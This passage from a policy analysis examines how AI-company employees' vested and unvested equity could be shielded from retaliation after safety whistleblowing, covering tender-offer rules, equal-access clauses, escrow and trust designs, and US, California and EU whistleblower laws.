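The US securities rules that require tender offers to be open to every holder of a class of shares normally do not cover private companies such as OpenAI. SEC Rule 14d-10 applies when someone makes a tender offer for a class of shares registered with the SEC. The bidder must open the offer to every holder of that class and pay everyone the highest price paid to anyone. Rule 13e-4 imposes similar duties on companies buying back their own shares, but it covers only companies that have registered a class of shares and some others that must file public reports.

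A private company must register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. But the count leaves out most people who received their shares as pay, so a company can have thousands of employee shareholders and stay private.

Some of the SEC's other rules do apply to private tender offers. The offer must stay open for at least twenty business days, the buyer must pay promptly, and nobody may mislead the holders. These rules help people invited to sell, but they don't give anyone a right to be invited.

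State company law adds only a little protection for shareholders excluded from sales. In *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993), the Delaware Supreme Court let a company give its employee shareholders ways to cash out that other shareholders did not have. The company had ordinary business reasons for the difference, so a court might well be less forgiving if a critic could prove that directors had excluded the critic as punishment. However, the company would hold most of the evidence of motive. Delaware also lets a limited liability company, the form OpenAI used to hold staff units, waive many of its managers' duties by contract. For now, a holder who wants equal access to share sales needs a written agreement that guarantees it.

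### The company's reasons for choosing sellers

One reason companies want discretion over share sales is to keep the number of shareholders below the level at which they must register. That justifies control over who buys, but a tender offer usually moves shares from many employees to a few investors, so excluding former employees keeps the number of shareholders higher. The buyer's limited budget is a better reason to restrict sales, but the company can handle that by cutting everyone's sale by the same percentage.

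Competition is a more serious concern. A company may not want to enrich people who have joined a rival, and the offer documents may contain financial information useful to that rival. A confidentiality agreement would deal with much of the risk of sharing the documents, and former employees who join a rival have still earned their vested shares. Goldman points out that three of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, seemed to meet the criteria for the SoftBank sale. It is unknown whether they sold any shares, but OpenAI evidently saw no need to bar the leaders of its closest competitor.

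Smalera describes the tender offer as a way of paying staff, and the strongest reason for giving current employees better access to it is that this encourages them to stay. But many people feel free to criticise an employer only after leaving, so a rule that makes leaving expensive also discourages criticism. A company can use new grants or cash to reward staff for staying, without restricting shares that other people have already earned.

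A reasonable compromise would let the company set a higher limit for current employees if it guaranteed that every former employee could sell a fixed minimum, such as $2 million or a fifth of their holding, whichever is larger. The employee in the example could then sell all their shares. The company can justify different terms for former employees as a group because it wants to retain staff, but that doesn't justify singling out one of them.

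### Terms for an equal-access clause

The right place for these terms is the equity agreement, because a company can change an internal policy whenever it likes. A drafter could start from this wording:

1. Every holder of vested equity may take part in any sale that the company arranges or approves, at the same price, on the same dates and up to the same limit, whether or not they still work for the company.
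2. If holders offer more than the buyer will take, the company will reduce every holder's sale by the same percentage.
3. The company may exclude a holder only on a ground listed in this agreement. Criticism of the company and good-faith reports of risk are never grounds for exclusion.
4. The company will give an excluded holder its reasons in writing on the day the offer opens.
5. The company will not require a holder to release claims or promise silence in order to sell.
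6. An independent reviewer will decide any objection before the offer closes, and the company must prove its ground for exclusion.
7. If the company wrongly excludes a holder, it will buy the shares they asked to sell at the offer price, unless they prefer to keep them.

A company that adopts the compromise on retention would change the first two terms to allow the higher limit and guarantee the minimum. The phrase "arranges or approves" matters because an outside investor may be the formal buyer while the company controls the sale by lifting its transfer restrictions. The permitted grounds for exclusion should be few and easy to check, such as a court order freezing the shares or a law that forbids the buyer to pay that person. A broad ground such as "conduct harmful to the company" would restore most of the discretion that the clause is meant to remove.

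Twenty business days leave enough time for a quick review. The holder could have five days to object and the reviewer another ten to decide, leaving a week to complete the sale. The reviewer could be an arbitrator whom both sides accept and the company pays. The company should reserve part of the buyer's commitment for disputed shares, because a holder who wins the review may be unable to sell if the buyer has already spent its money.

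The buyout is for cases in which the review comes too late or reaches the wrong decision. In the earlier example, if the share price fell 50%, the company would pay $1 million for shares now worth $500,000, leaving the employee with the same amount as the colleague. If the price rose 50%, the employee would keep the shares and could claim the cost of going without cash, such as the $100,000 it would cost to borrow $1 million for a year at 10%.

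The company might object that this lets the holder look back and choose whichever result is better. That is partly true, but the company can avoid the cost by not excluding people wrongly. To keep the choice fair, the holder should state during the original offer how many shares they want to sell, and should have only a short time, perhaps ten business days after winning, to choose between the money and the shares. Placing the shares or money with a third party would reduce the risk that the company can't pay.

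An equal-access clause cannot make a company hold a tender offer. But a company that cancelled one to punish a single critic would also prevent its current staff from selling shares in it, and few managers would want to explain that decision to them.

### After a public listing

Equal-access clauses matter most while a company is private. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but, according to 李, had not announced a date. At Anthropic, the November listing has largely replaced tender offers with a lock-up.

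Insiders usually make the lock-up promise to the underwriters, the banks that run the offering. Employees often make a similar promise, called a market standoff, to the company in their equity papers. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* notes that the customary period is 180 days, and Anthropic considered a longer one. It chose to release shares in stages. According to MarketWatch, at most 303 million shares will be released on December 15 and again on January 5, and at most 353 million on January 19 and again on February 2. With the first-day sales, that comes to about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion that the lock-up and standoff agreements cover. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its results for 2026.

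Most of the stock therefore stays locked up well into 2027. During that time, a former employee bears the same price risk as someone who has missed a tender offer. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. The important difference is that Anthropic's schedule applies to broad groups and appears in a public document, so a manager can't quietly make one critic wait longer to sell.

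Some shareholders could still be favoured over others. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself at a fixed $83 a share, while other staff had to wait for trading to begin and take the market price. The law firm Cooley's model prospectus also bars sales during the lock-up "without the prior written consent" of another party, normally the lead underwriters, who could release some holders early and not others. A drafter should require any early release to cover all employees and former employees in the same proportion.

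Listed companies also commonly bar current staff from trading for several weeks around each set of results. Insider-trading law can be a more difficult obstacle for a whistleblower. An employee who learns before the public does that a model has failed an important safety test may hold information that would move the share price. Selling shares before that information is public could be a crime, even if the employee is trying to make it public. SEC rules partly solve this by allowing trading plans that sell shares automatically on dates or at prices chosen in advance. The employee has to set up the plan before learning anything important, and those who aren't directors or senior officers must then wait thirty days before the first sale. Someone who joins a safety team at a listed company would be wise to set up a plan early.

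## Placing equity beyond the employer's reach: escrow, trusts and irrevocable vesting

An equal-access clause leaves the company in control of its share register, the official record of who owns its shares. If managers break the clause or cancel a critic's shares, the critic has to sue to undo it. Stronger designs remove that control in advance, so that a company with a grievance has to go to court before it can act against the critic's shares.

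Few published proposals for AI companies go that far. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of frontier AI, describes lost equity as a form of retaliation. It calls for rewards for whistleblowers and repeats the right-to-warn letter's guarantee against hindering any vested benefit. Gitau and colleagues would let courts award accelerated vesting, but only after the whistleblower has won. In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, Adam Scholl proposed that companies stop giving equity to the people who judge how dangerous their models are. A commenter replied that even OpenAI and Anthropic can't just double everyone's salary. For the illustrative employee, the switch would cost an extra $280,000 a year in cash. A company could probably afford that for a small safety team, but it wouldn't protect the $2 million in shares the employee already has.

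None of these proposals puts the shares in independent hands. The models for doing so come from pensions, executive pay and company sales.

| Design | Who holds title | Who can block a sale | What releases the equity | Who decides disputes | Rough cost for one holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise never to cancel | Employee | Company | Nothing to release | Court or arbitrator, after the harm | Almost nothing |
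| Term that needs the holder's consent to change | Employee | Company | Nothing to release | Court or arbitrator, after the harm | Legal drafting, once |
| Independent escrow | Employee | Company, and the agent until release | A fixed date, an approved sale or a ruling | Arbitrator named in advance | A few thousand dollars a year |
| Trust | Trustee, for the employee's benefit | Company, unless it waives its transfer rules | The employee's request or an approved sale | Trustee, then a court or arbitrator | $5,000 to $20,000 a year |
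| Continued or accelerated vesting | Company until vesting, then employee or trustee | Company | Dismissal after a report, and ideally an independent finding | Independent reviewer | Up to the whole unvested grant, here $560,000 |

The fees are estimates, and a plan covering thousands of employees would cost much less per person.

### Promises and consent

The weakest design is a bare promise, such as the one in OpenAI's May 2024 memo. According to AIWI, Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. A holder who relied on such a promise could argue that it binds the company, but would have to do so after losing the shares, and might have to persuade managers who never made the promise. Bullock and Arnold write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the damage had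 already been done by the time OpenAI promised not to enforce its terms.

A contract term that the company cannot change without the holder's consent gives better protection. Many equity plans already forbid amendments that materially harm an existing grant, but the plan is only one of several documents that affect the shares. OpenAI's forfeiture condition, for example, was in the Aestas company agreement. A drafter therefore needs matching terms in the plan, the grant, the bylaws and the agreement of any holding company. Delaware law helps a little with corporations, because a new transfer restriction doesn't bind shares already issued unless the holder agreed to it or voted for it. A merger can still convert everyone's shares into something else, so the protection should also bind any successor.

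Companies can also pressure employees into consenting to amendments. Most people who received OpenAI's exit papers signed within days, and they might well have signed an amendment too. It is harder to pressure a group into consenting collectively. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. A company could give a similar class a veto over changes to the company's equity protections, provided former employees could vote too.

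### Escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and releases it only when conditions fixed in advance are met. In sales of private companies, the buyer routinely pays part of the price, traditionally about a tenth, to a bank, which keeps it for a year or so in case the seller's statements about the business prove false. If the buyer makes a claim, the bank pays out the undisputed amount on the agreed date and keeps the rest until it receives a joint instruction from both sides or a final ruling.

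Copying this arrangement directly would favor the employer too much, because the company could freeze a critic's shares for months by refusing to sign the joint instruction. A whistleblower's escrow agent should come from outside the company and release the shares on the agreed date unless an arbitrator has ordered otherwise. Startups often appoint their own company secretary to hold an employee's unvested shares in escrow, but they do this to make the shares easy for the company to take back.

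Most startup shares are electronic entries, so an escrow agent has no certificate to hold, and whoever runs the register can delete an entry. Lenders who take such shares as security solve this with a control agreement, in which the company promises to follow a third party's instructions about the shares without further consent from the registered owner. A whistleblower escrow could use the same kind of agreement, with an added term that bars the company from cancelling or moving the shares without the escrow agent's signature.

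### Trusts

A trustee becomes the registered owner of the shares and owes legal duties to the employee. It receives the offer documents in a sale and can sue the company in its own name. One trustee could also pool every employee's shares. If the company saw only the trustee's name and a total, excluding one critic from a sale would be much harder. The trustee would have to track each person's tax and selling limit. Companies would worry about giving an outsider a large block of votes, but the trustee could vote each person's shares as that person instructs.

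American employers have used trusts for executive pay for decades. In a rabbi trust, the employer sets aside assets for future pay and cannot take them back for its own use. If the employer becomes insolvent, its creditors can still reach the assets. The executive owes no income tax until the trust pays out. A secular trust also protects the assets from the employer's creditors, but the executive owes tax as soon as the right to them vests.

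The rabbi trust is the closer precedent because it protects executives from a later management that would rather not pay them. Some companies agree to fund one automatically when a takeover approaches. A secular trust is only slightly safer if it holds nothing but the employer's shares, since those are usually worthless in an insolvency. The extra safety would matter more for cash, such as the proceeds of a sale during a dispute.

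### What pension law already does

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main federal law on workplace pensions, gives American workers stronger rights over their pensions than AI employees usually have over their equity. An employer generally cannot take back a vested pension, even for misconduct, and a trustee must normally hold the plan's assets. In *Guidry v. Sheet Metal Workers* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to let a union take the pension of an official who had embezzled from it, though the union could still pursue the official's other assets. Under a similar rule for equity, an AI company alleging a leak would have to prove its loss, as it would against a former employee with no shares.

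ERISA also forbids employers from firing people to stop a benefit from vesting. Perry McClendon, whose case against Ingersoll-Rand reached the Supreme Court in 1990, alleged that the company had fired him after nine years and eight months to avoid a pension that would vest at ten years. His allegation resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. The worker has to prove the employer's intent, which is difficult if the employer has a plausible complaint about the worker's performance.

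Ordinary stock grants mostly fall outside ERISA because they are bonuses rather than retirement plans. To give them equivalent protections, an AI company would have to write those protections into its contracts, or Congress would have to extend the law.

### No buyer, no permission and an early tax bill

Placing shares in escrow or a trust doesn't make them easier to sell. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares, according to Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*. Ho advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the price might plausibly fall by half after a listing. He could not sell his own shares until after the listing and the lock-up. Nobody appears to have threatened his shares, and a trustee would have had to wait just as long to sell them.

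Some private companies run employee stock ownership plans, which are retirement plans that hold the employer's shares. Under pension law, a departing worker who receives shares with no public market can require the company to buy them at fair value, although the company may pay over several years. An AI company could offer a more limited version of this right to whistleblowers who have had no other chance to sell.

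Transfer restrictions are a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI (2025) warned that any transfer or pledge of its equity without its written consent is void, and that unauthorised deals may invalidate the equity. An employee who quietly moved shares into a protective trust might therefore lose them. Before its listing, Anthropic also barred special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold an investment, from acquiring its stock. Many companies permit transfers to family trusts, but the trustee takes the shares with the old conditions attached. If those conditions allow forfeiture for criticism, the trustee has to hand the shares back when the employee criticises the company, so custody helps only once the forfeiture terms have been removed.

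The same restrictions stop employees from passing the price risk to someone else. The online dialogue *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation* considers whether a safety researcher could sell future Google shares in advance at a fixed price. The concern was conflict of interest, since a researcher who testifies to Congress should feel free to say things that would hurt the share price. Someone who reports a risk would benefit from such a sale for the same reason. At OpenAI, the sale would be a "forward" contract, which the company's notice lists as a violation of its rules.

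Protecting equity can create a tax problem for the employee. Private companies often grant RSUs that vest only after the employee has worked for a set period and the company has been listed or sold. The employee owes income tax only once both conditions are met. If the company waived the listing-or-sale condition to put a reporter's RSUs beyond its reach, the tax would come due early. If the illustrative employee's $2 million were in such RSUs, then at an assumed combined rate of 45% they would owe $900,000, more than three years of cash salary, on shares that nobody was offering to buy.

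Leaving the listing condition in place and removing only the company's power to cancel would usually be safer. Shares that the employee already owns are simpler, because moving them into a trust for the employee's own benefit normally triggers no income tax. Congress lets some employees of private companies postpone income tax on new shares for up to five years, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires them to keep the shares in escrow during that time. That escrow secures the tax, but it could operate alongside one that protects the employee. A tax lawyer should check any such plan, since mistakes with deferred pay can cost the employee an additional 20% federal tax.

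### Unvested equity and opportunistic reports

Unvested equity is harder to protect because the employee still has to earn it. Ending the vesting cliff, as OpenAI has done, helps new staff, but an employee with two years of grants still to vest has $560,000 at stake at the illustrative pay level.

Many executive contracts provide that unvested equity vests immediately if another company takes over the employer and then dismisses the executive. An equity plan could similarly protect employees dismissed after a good-faith report, either by vesting their equity immediately or by letting it continue to vest on the original dates. Immediate vesting is the stronger deterrent to retaliation, but it gives the dismissed employee now what a colleague must work two more years to earn. Continued vesting narrows the gap between them and spreads the tax over the remaining vesting dates.

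Either version could attract reports from people who expect to lose their jobs. An employee who knows that a bad review is coming could write to the board the week before. If grants kept vesting during a three-month review, even a weak report would earn the employee in the example $70,000. A 10% chance of convincing the reviewer and getting the full $560,000 would be worth another $56,000 on average.

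The company can remove most of the temptation by making release depend on an independent finding that the reporter reasonably believed the report. A custodian would hold whatever vested during the review and return it to the company if the reporter lost. The reporter would no longer receive the $70,000 automatically. A competent reviewer should reject most weak reports, while people who made an honest mistake would still qualify. The unvested grants should lapse as usual if documents from before the report show that the company had already decided to dismiss the reporter.

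Some employees with a real concern will not report it until their jobs are at risk. The company will then learn of the danger later than it should have, but paying for continued vesting in a few such cases seems a tolerable price for learning of it at all.

Honest reporters have the opposite worry, that a reviewer will dismiss a technical judgement made under pressure. A dated opinion from an independent expert, obtained beforehand, would be good evidence that the reporter's belief was reasonable. Gitau and colleagues describe Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets insiders consult such experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

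### A sample arrangement

The illustrative employee has $2 million in vested shares, which they own outright, and $560,000 in grants due to vest over two years at $70,000 a quarter. The company could agree to the following terms when it makes the grants, ideally for all staff:

1. The company may not cancel vested shares for any reason, or buy them back without the holder's consent.
2. An independent trustee holds the vested shares for the employee and votes and sells them on the employee's instructions. The company consents in advance to the transfer into the trust and admits the trustee to every sale open to staff.
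3. If the company dismisses the employee within twelve months of a report of risk, unvested grants keep vesting on their original dates. The trustee holds them until a review panel rules, which it must do within ninety days.
4. The panel releases the grants if the employee reasonably believed the report, unless the company proves that it would have dismissed them anyway. Forcing someone to resign counts as dismissal.
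5. A company that alleges a breach of confidentiality must claim damages. While the claim is pending, the panel may order the trustee to keep back up to $200,000 of sale proceeds for at most six months.
6. If an employee dismissed after a report has had no chance to sell for a year, the company buys up to $200,000 of their vested shares at fair value, and does so again each year until a sale opens.
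7. The company pays the trustee and the panel. Any change needs the consent of both the employee and the trustee.

The company and the staff could each choose one member of the panel, and those two could choose the chair. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the chair instead. Its trustees are financially disinterested and are meant to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. But the Trust can also elect most of the company's directors, so a whistleblower who accuses the board of ignoring a danger may reasonably want someone more distant to choose the chair.

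### Resignation, dismissal and an alleged leak

Suppose the employee resigns over a rushed release and criticises the company in an interview. The trustee keeps the $2 million in shares, and the employee doesn't have to sign anything to keep them. At the next tender offer, the trustee sells as many as the employee wants and the offer allows. The $560,000 in unvested grants lapses, as it would for anyone who resigned, so these terms would not have helped Jacob Coxon.

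Now suppose the employee stays, and on March 1 tells the board that a model has failed a biological weapons test. The company dismisses them on April 15 for poor performance. The vested shares remain in the trust, and the $70,000 instalment due on June 30 goes to the trustee. In early July the panel finds that the employee's belief was reasonable and that the earliest written complaint about their work dates from March 20, after the report. It rejects the company's defence and releases the $70,000. The employee receives the other $490,000 on the original dates. If the company had shown that it decided in February to dismiss the employee, it would have recovered the whole $560,000, however reasonable the report.

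This arrangement doesn't replace the salary that even a successful whistleblower has lost, so they would have to negotiate or sue for it. A former xAI engineer sued the company in 2026, claiming it had fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

An alleged leak is the hardest case because the company may be right. Suppose a newspaper prints details of the failed test. The company accuses the former employee of leaking the dangerous prompts, and the employee says they described only the result. The company holds most of the evidence and wrote the definition of confidential information. Its interest in secrecy may also go beyond protecting the prompts. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes from dismissals at OpenAI that AI labs alone currently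 decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company with that much control shouldn't also be able to decide whether there was a breach and collect the penalty.

Under the sample terms, the employee could still sell $1 million of shares in a tender offer while the company's claim was pending. If the panel thought the claim strong enough to order the maximum holdback, the employee would receive $800,000 at once and the trustee would keep $200,000 in cash, which would no longer rise or fall with the share price. If the company then proved a loss of $50,000, it would receive that amount and the employee would get the other $150,000. If the company had proved nothing after six months, the employee would get the full $200,000.

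The $200,000 limits only what the trustee keeps back. If an employee caused far more harm than that, for example by stealing model weights, a court could still award the company more. A judge could also freeze more of the employee's assets in a serious case, and prosecutors could bring charges for theft of trade secrets. The company would lose only the power to take the $2 million first and leave the employee to fight for its return.

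## Writing equity into anti-retaliation law

The arrangements described so far all need the company's agreement, which a company inclined to punish critics is unlikely to give. A statute binds every employer, including those whose staff signed poor terms years ago.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S.1792 in the Senate. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025. It would forbid employers to punish people who report AI dangers or violations. An employer that did so would owe double back pay, or twice the pay lost to the retaliation. The bill does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether equity, which makes up half of the illustrative employee's pay, counts as back pay.

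### Where each text stands in December 2026

S.1792 went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) still listed that as its latest action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The House passed its own defence bill in July. In its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the trade association ASA expected no vote on a compromise with the Senate until after the November elections. It is not clear whether the amendment is still under consideration, and it will become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass.

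Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a rival bill, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that they had not formally introduced it. Many observers doubted that it could get through committee or the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

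This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and take it back through committee. This applies to S.1792, its House companion, and the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill that one congressman hoped to bring to a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). It also applies to the defence amendment if the defence bill fails or leaves it out. A discussion draft has no formal status, but its sponsors would also have to start over.

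Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Union has had a general whistleblower directive since 2019. Under the AI Act's timetable, the directive has expressly covered violations of that Act since August 2, 2026.

| Text | Status | Dangers that break no law | People covered | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.1792 | In committee, lapses in January | Covered if the company failed to respond appropriately | Current and former employees and contractors | Not mentioned |
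| Defence bill amendment | Depends on the final defence bill | Nearly the same as S.1792 | Employees and contractors | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Uncertain | Same as S.1792 | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | In force | Only catastrophic risks | Employees in certain safety roles | Not mentioned |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Mostly not covered, but the AI Act makes many dangers unlawful | Almost anyone who works with the company, and shareholders | Not mentioned, but victims are owed full compensation |

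### Which dangers an employee may report

S.1792 protects reports about AI-related violations of federal law and about security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system. It also protects reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This last category would protect the tester in the biological weapons example, even if the release was legal.

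Because of the words about an appropriate response, a company might argue that it added a filter before the release, and the case would then depend on whether the filter was good enough. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and makes the employee prove two things instead of one. They overstate the burden a little, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But a company knows more about its safeguards than most testers do, and deleting the phrase would avoid a dispute over whether those safeguards were adequate.

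The danger test comes from the law protecting federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A failed biological weapons test would probably qualify, but Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms would not. Jacob Coxon's warning about where the race between companies might lead would be a difficult case even if he had taken it to Congress.

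The *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published by Trahan's office, is harder to interpret. It protects reports of federal violations and "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' law, one of which contains the danger test. A court might extend that test to private workers, or hold that rules written for civil servants do not apply to them. Obernolte's office mentions only violations of federal AI law in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, which would help an employer argue for the narrower reading.

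The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make leading state anti-retaliation rules a national standard. But an employer could argue that the suspension covers SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks. If courts accepted that argument and read the federal danger test narrowly, a tester in California would have less protection than today.

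SB 53 protects reports of a specific and substantial danger only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The harm must come from a single incident and exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause it by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a later analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large.

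Employees can also report violations of SB 53's other rules. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company in the biological weapons example published a misleading account of the test, any of its employees could report that to the state. S.1792 doesn't cover violations of state law, so it would protect the same report only if the report involved a qualifying danger or a security lapse.

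The EU directive mainly protects reports of unlawful conduct, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model with a known biological weapons danger and poor safeguards could therefore be illegal. The directive applies through member states' national laws, so it can help staff in Paris or Dublin but would probably not stop a company from dismissing someone in San Francisco.

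### Who may report, and to whom

S.1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It leaves out many people who test models for outside organisations, because the AI company doesn't pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

A whistleblower law can fail because of a small error in defining whom it covers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to protect people who report fraud at public companies. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. AI companies can also have complicated structures. OpenAI, for example, long held staff equity through separate entities. S.1792 deals with such structures fairly well because it defines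 an employer as anyone who pays a person any compensation for work. That definition should include a holding company that issues units as pay, but the statute could name affiliates to remove any doubt.

An early version of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Letters in legislative files obtained by the San Francisco Public Press show strong objections to the early whistleblower terms. The final law excludes contractors. It protects reports of catastrophic risks that break no law only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members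 of the safety team. An engineer who comes across the biological weapons results by chance might have no protection for reporting them.

Under S.1792 an employee could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or someone at the company with authority to act. They would not have to try the company first. The bill doesn't protect people who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. The EU directive protects public disclosure on similar conditions. Ganz and Koch advised against protecting people who go to the press because it would be unprecedented in the United States. It would be new for private employees, but federal employees already have some protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with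 an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

SB 53's most useful addition is an internal reporting channel. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously. They must also update the reporter every month and share reports with directors every quarter. The EU directive requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. But LawAI found that SB 53 lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, while its ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe the report. Someone who sincerely reported a weak suspicion and then lost their anonymity might have no claim.

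### Whether taking equity counts as retaliation

Under S.1792, an employer may not dismiss, threaten, blacklist or "in any other manner discriminate" against a whistleblower in the terms of employment or post-employment. The word "post-employment" could help former employees who still hold shares. Someone excluded from a tender offer after leaving the company has lost no job or salary, but could argue that the exclusion is post-employment discrimination. Cancelling vested shares would be a clearer case.

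However, anti-retaliation law applies only if the employer acted because of a protected report. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers threatened the equity of everyone who left, including people who had never reported anything. S.1792 would stop a company from using such papers to block a report to Congress, because employees could not waive their rights under the bill. It would not clearly stop the company from cancelling the equity of someone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company in a newspaper. Under the bill, Daniel Kokotajlo would have faced much the same choice between signing and risking his equity.

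Gitau and colleagues would make it unlawful even to impose an agreement that discourages protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency. Sayidali and colleagues also want the law to include a sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That sentence should also name denial of access to equity sales, and it should forbid companies from making vested equity depend on a promise of silence, whether or not anyone has made a report.

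### Proving why the company acted

Under S.1792, the employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law protecting airline workers. The employee must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

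In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same burdens, need not prove retaliatory intent. This standard would help an employee excluded from a tender offer, who could point to the report and the otherwise unexplained exclusion. The company would then have to produce convincing evidence of another reason. SB 53 also shifts the burden to the employer. The EU directive goes further and presumes retaliation once a person shows that they made a report and suffered harm.

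S.1792 appears to give employees six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the airline law whose procedure it borrows allows only ninety days. An employee who relied on the six years could therefore lose the claim by the fourth month. Congress could fix this with one line giving employees at least a year to complain, ideally counted from the day they learn of the retaliation, because a former employee may not hear about a share sale until it is over.

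### Why a court might leave equity out

An employee who wins under S.1792 would receive reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and any other appropriate remedy. This wording is broad enough to let a court restore cancelled vested shares. Gitau and colleagues think employees would likely recover those shares and that unvested equity could count as back pay, but they describe the case law as thin and contested.

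The word "pay" is one source of doubt. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The decision concerned California's Labor Code, so it would not bind a federal court interpreting "back pay" in a new federal law, and it does not prevent an employee from claiming lost options as contract damages. Employers could still plausibly cite it to argue that equity is not "pay". That argument might be weaker for RSUs and ordinary shares, which have value even if the share price never rises.

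Unvested equity raises another problem because the employee has not finished earning it. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let an employer withhold restricted stock from an employee who had resigned before it vested. A dismissed whistleblower has a better argument, since the employer prevented them from working until the equity vested. But the company may reply that the employee would have left anyway.

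A court must also value the shares. A private company has no daily share price, and its value can change greatly during a case. If two years of grants were worth $560,000 when they should have vested and the price then rose by half, they would be worth $840,000 at judgment. After doubling, the choice of valuation date would change the award by $560,000. Judges are wary of awarding damages they consider speculative, and a company could use this uncertainty to argue for the lowest figure or for nothing.

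### What two lost years would be worth

Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses the illustrative employee, who wins the case two years later. By then, the employee has lost $560,000 in cash and $560,000 in equity that would have vested. Courts normally subtract what the person earned elsewhere, so suppose the employee made $200,000 from consulting. The calculation uses the share price at dismissal and leaves out interest, tax and legal fees.

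| | Equity not counted | Equity counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over two years | $560,000 | $1.12 million |
| Double back pay with no new earnings | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| Loss after deducting $200,000 | $360,000 | $920,000 |
| Double back pay after the deduction | $720,000 | $1.84 million |
| Added for $2 million in unsaleable vested shares | Nothing | Nothing |

If the employee earned nothing elsewhere, doubling the cash alone would exactly cover their loss. The doubling, which Congress presumably intends as an extra deterrent, would then only replace the missing equity. If they had consulting income, they would still be $200,000 short of their real loss of $920,000. Someone with 57% of their pay in equity, the top of Gitau and colleagues' range for Anthropic's engineers, would recover only 86% of their lost pay even with no new earnings.

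These figures assume that the court subtracts the consulting income before doubling. The bill's phrase "otherwise owed" suggests that order but does not settle it. Subtracting it after doubling would add $200,000 to either award.

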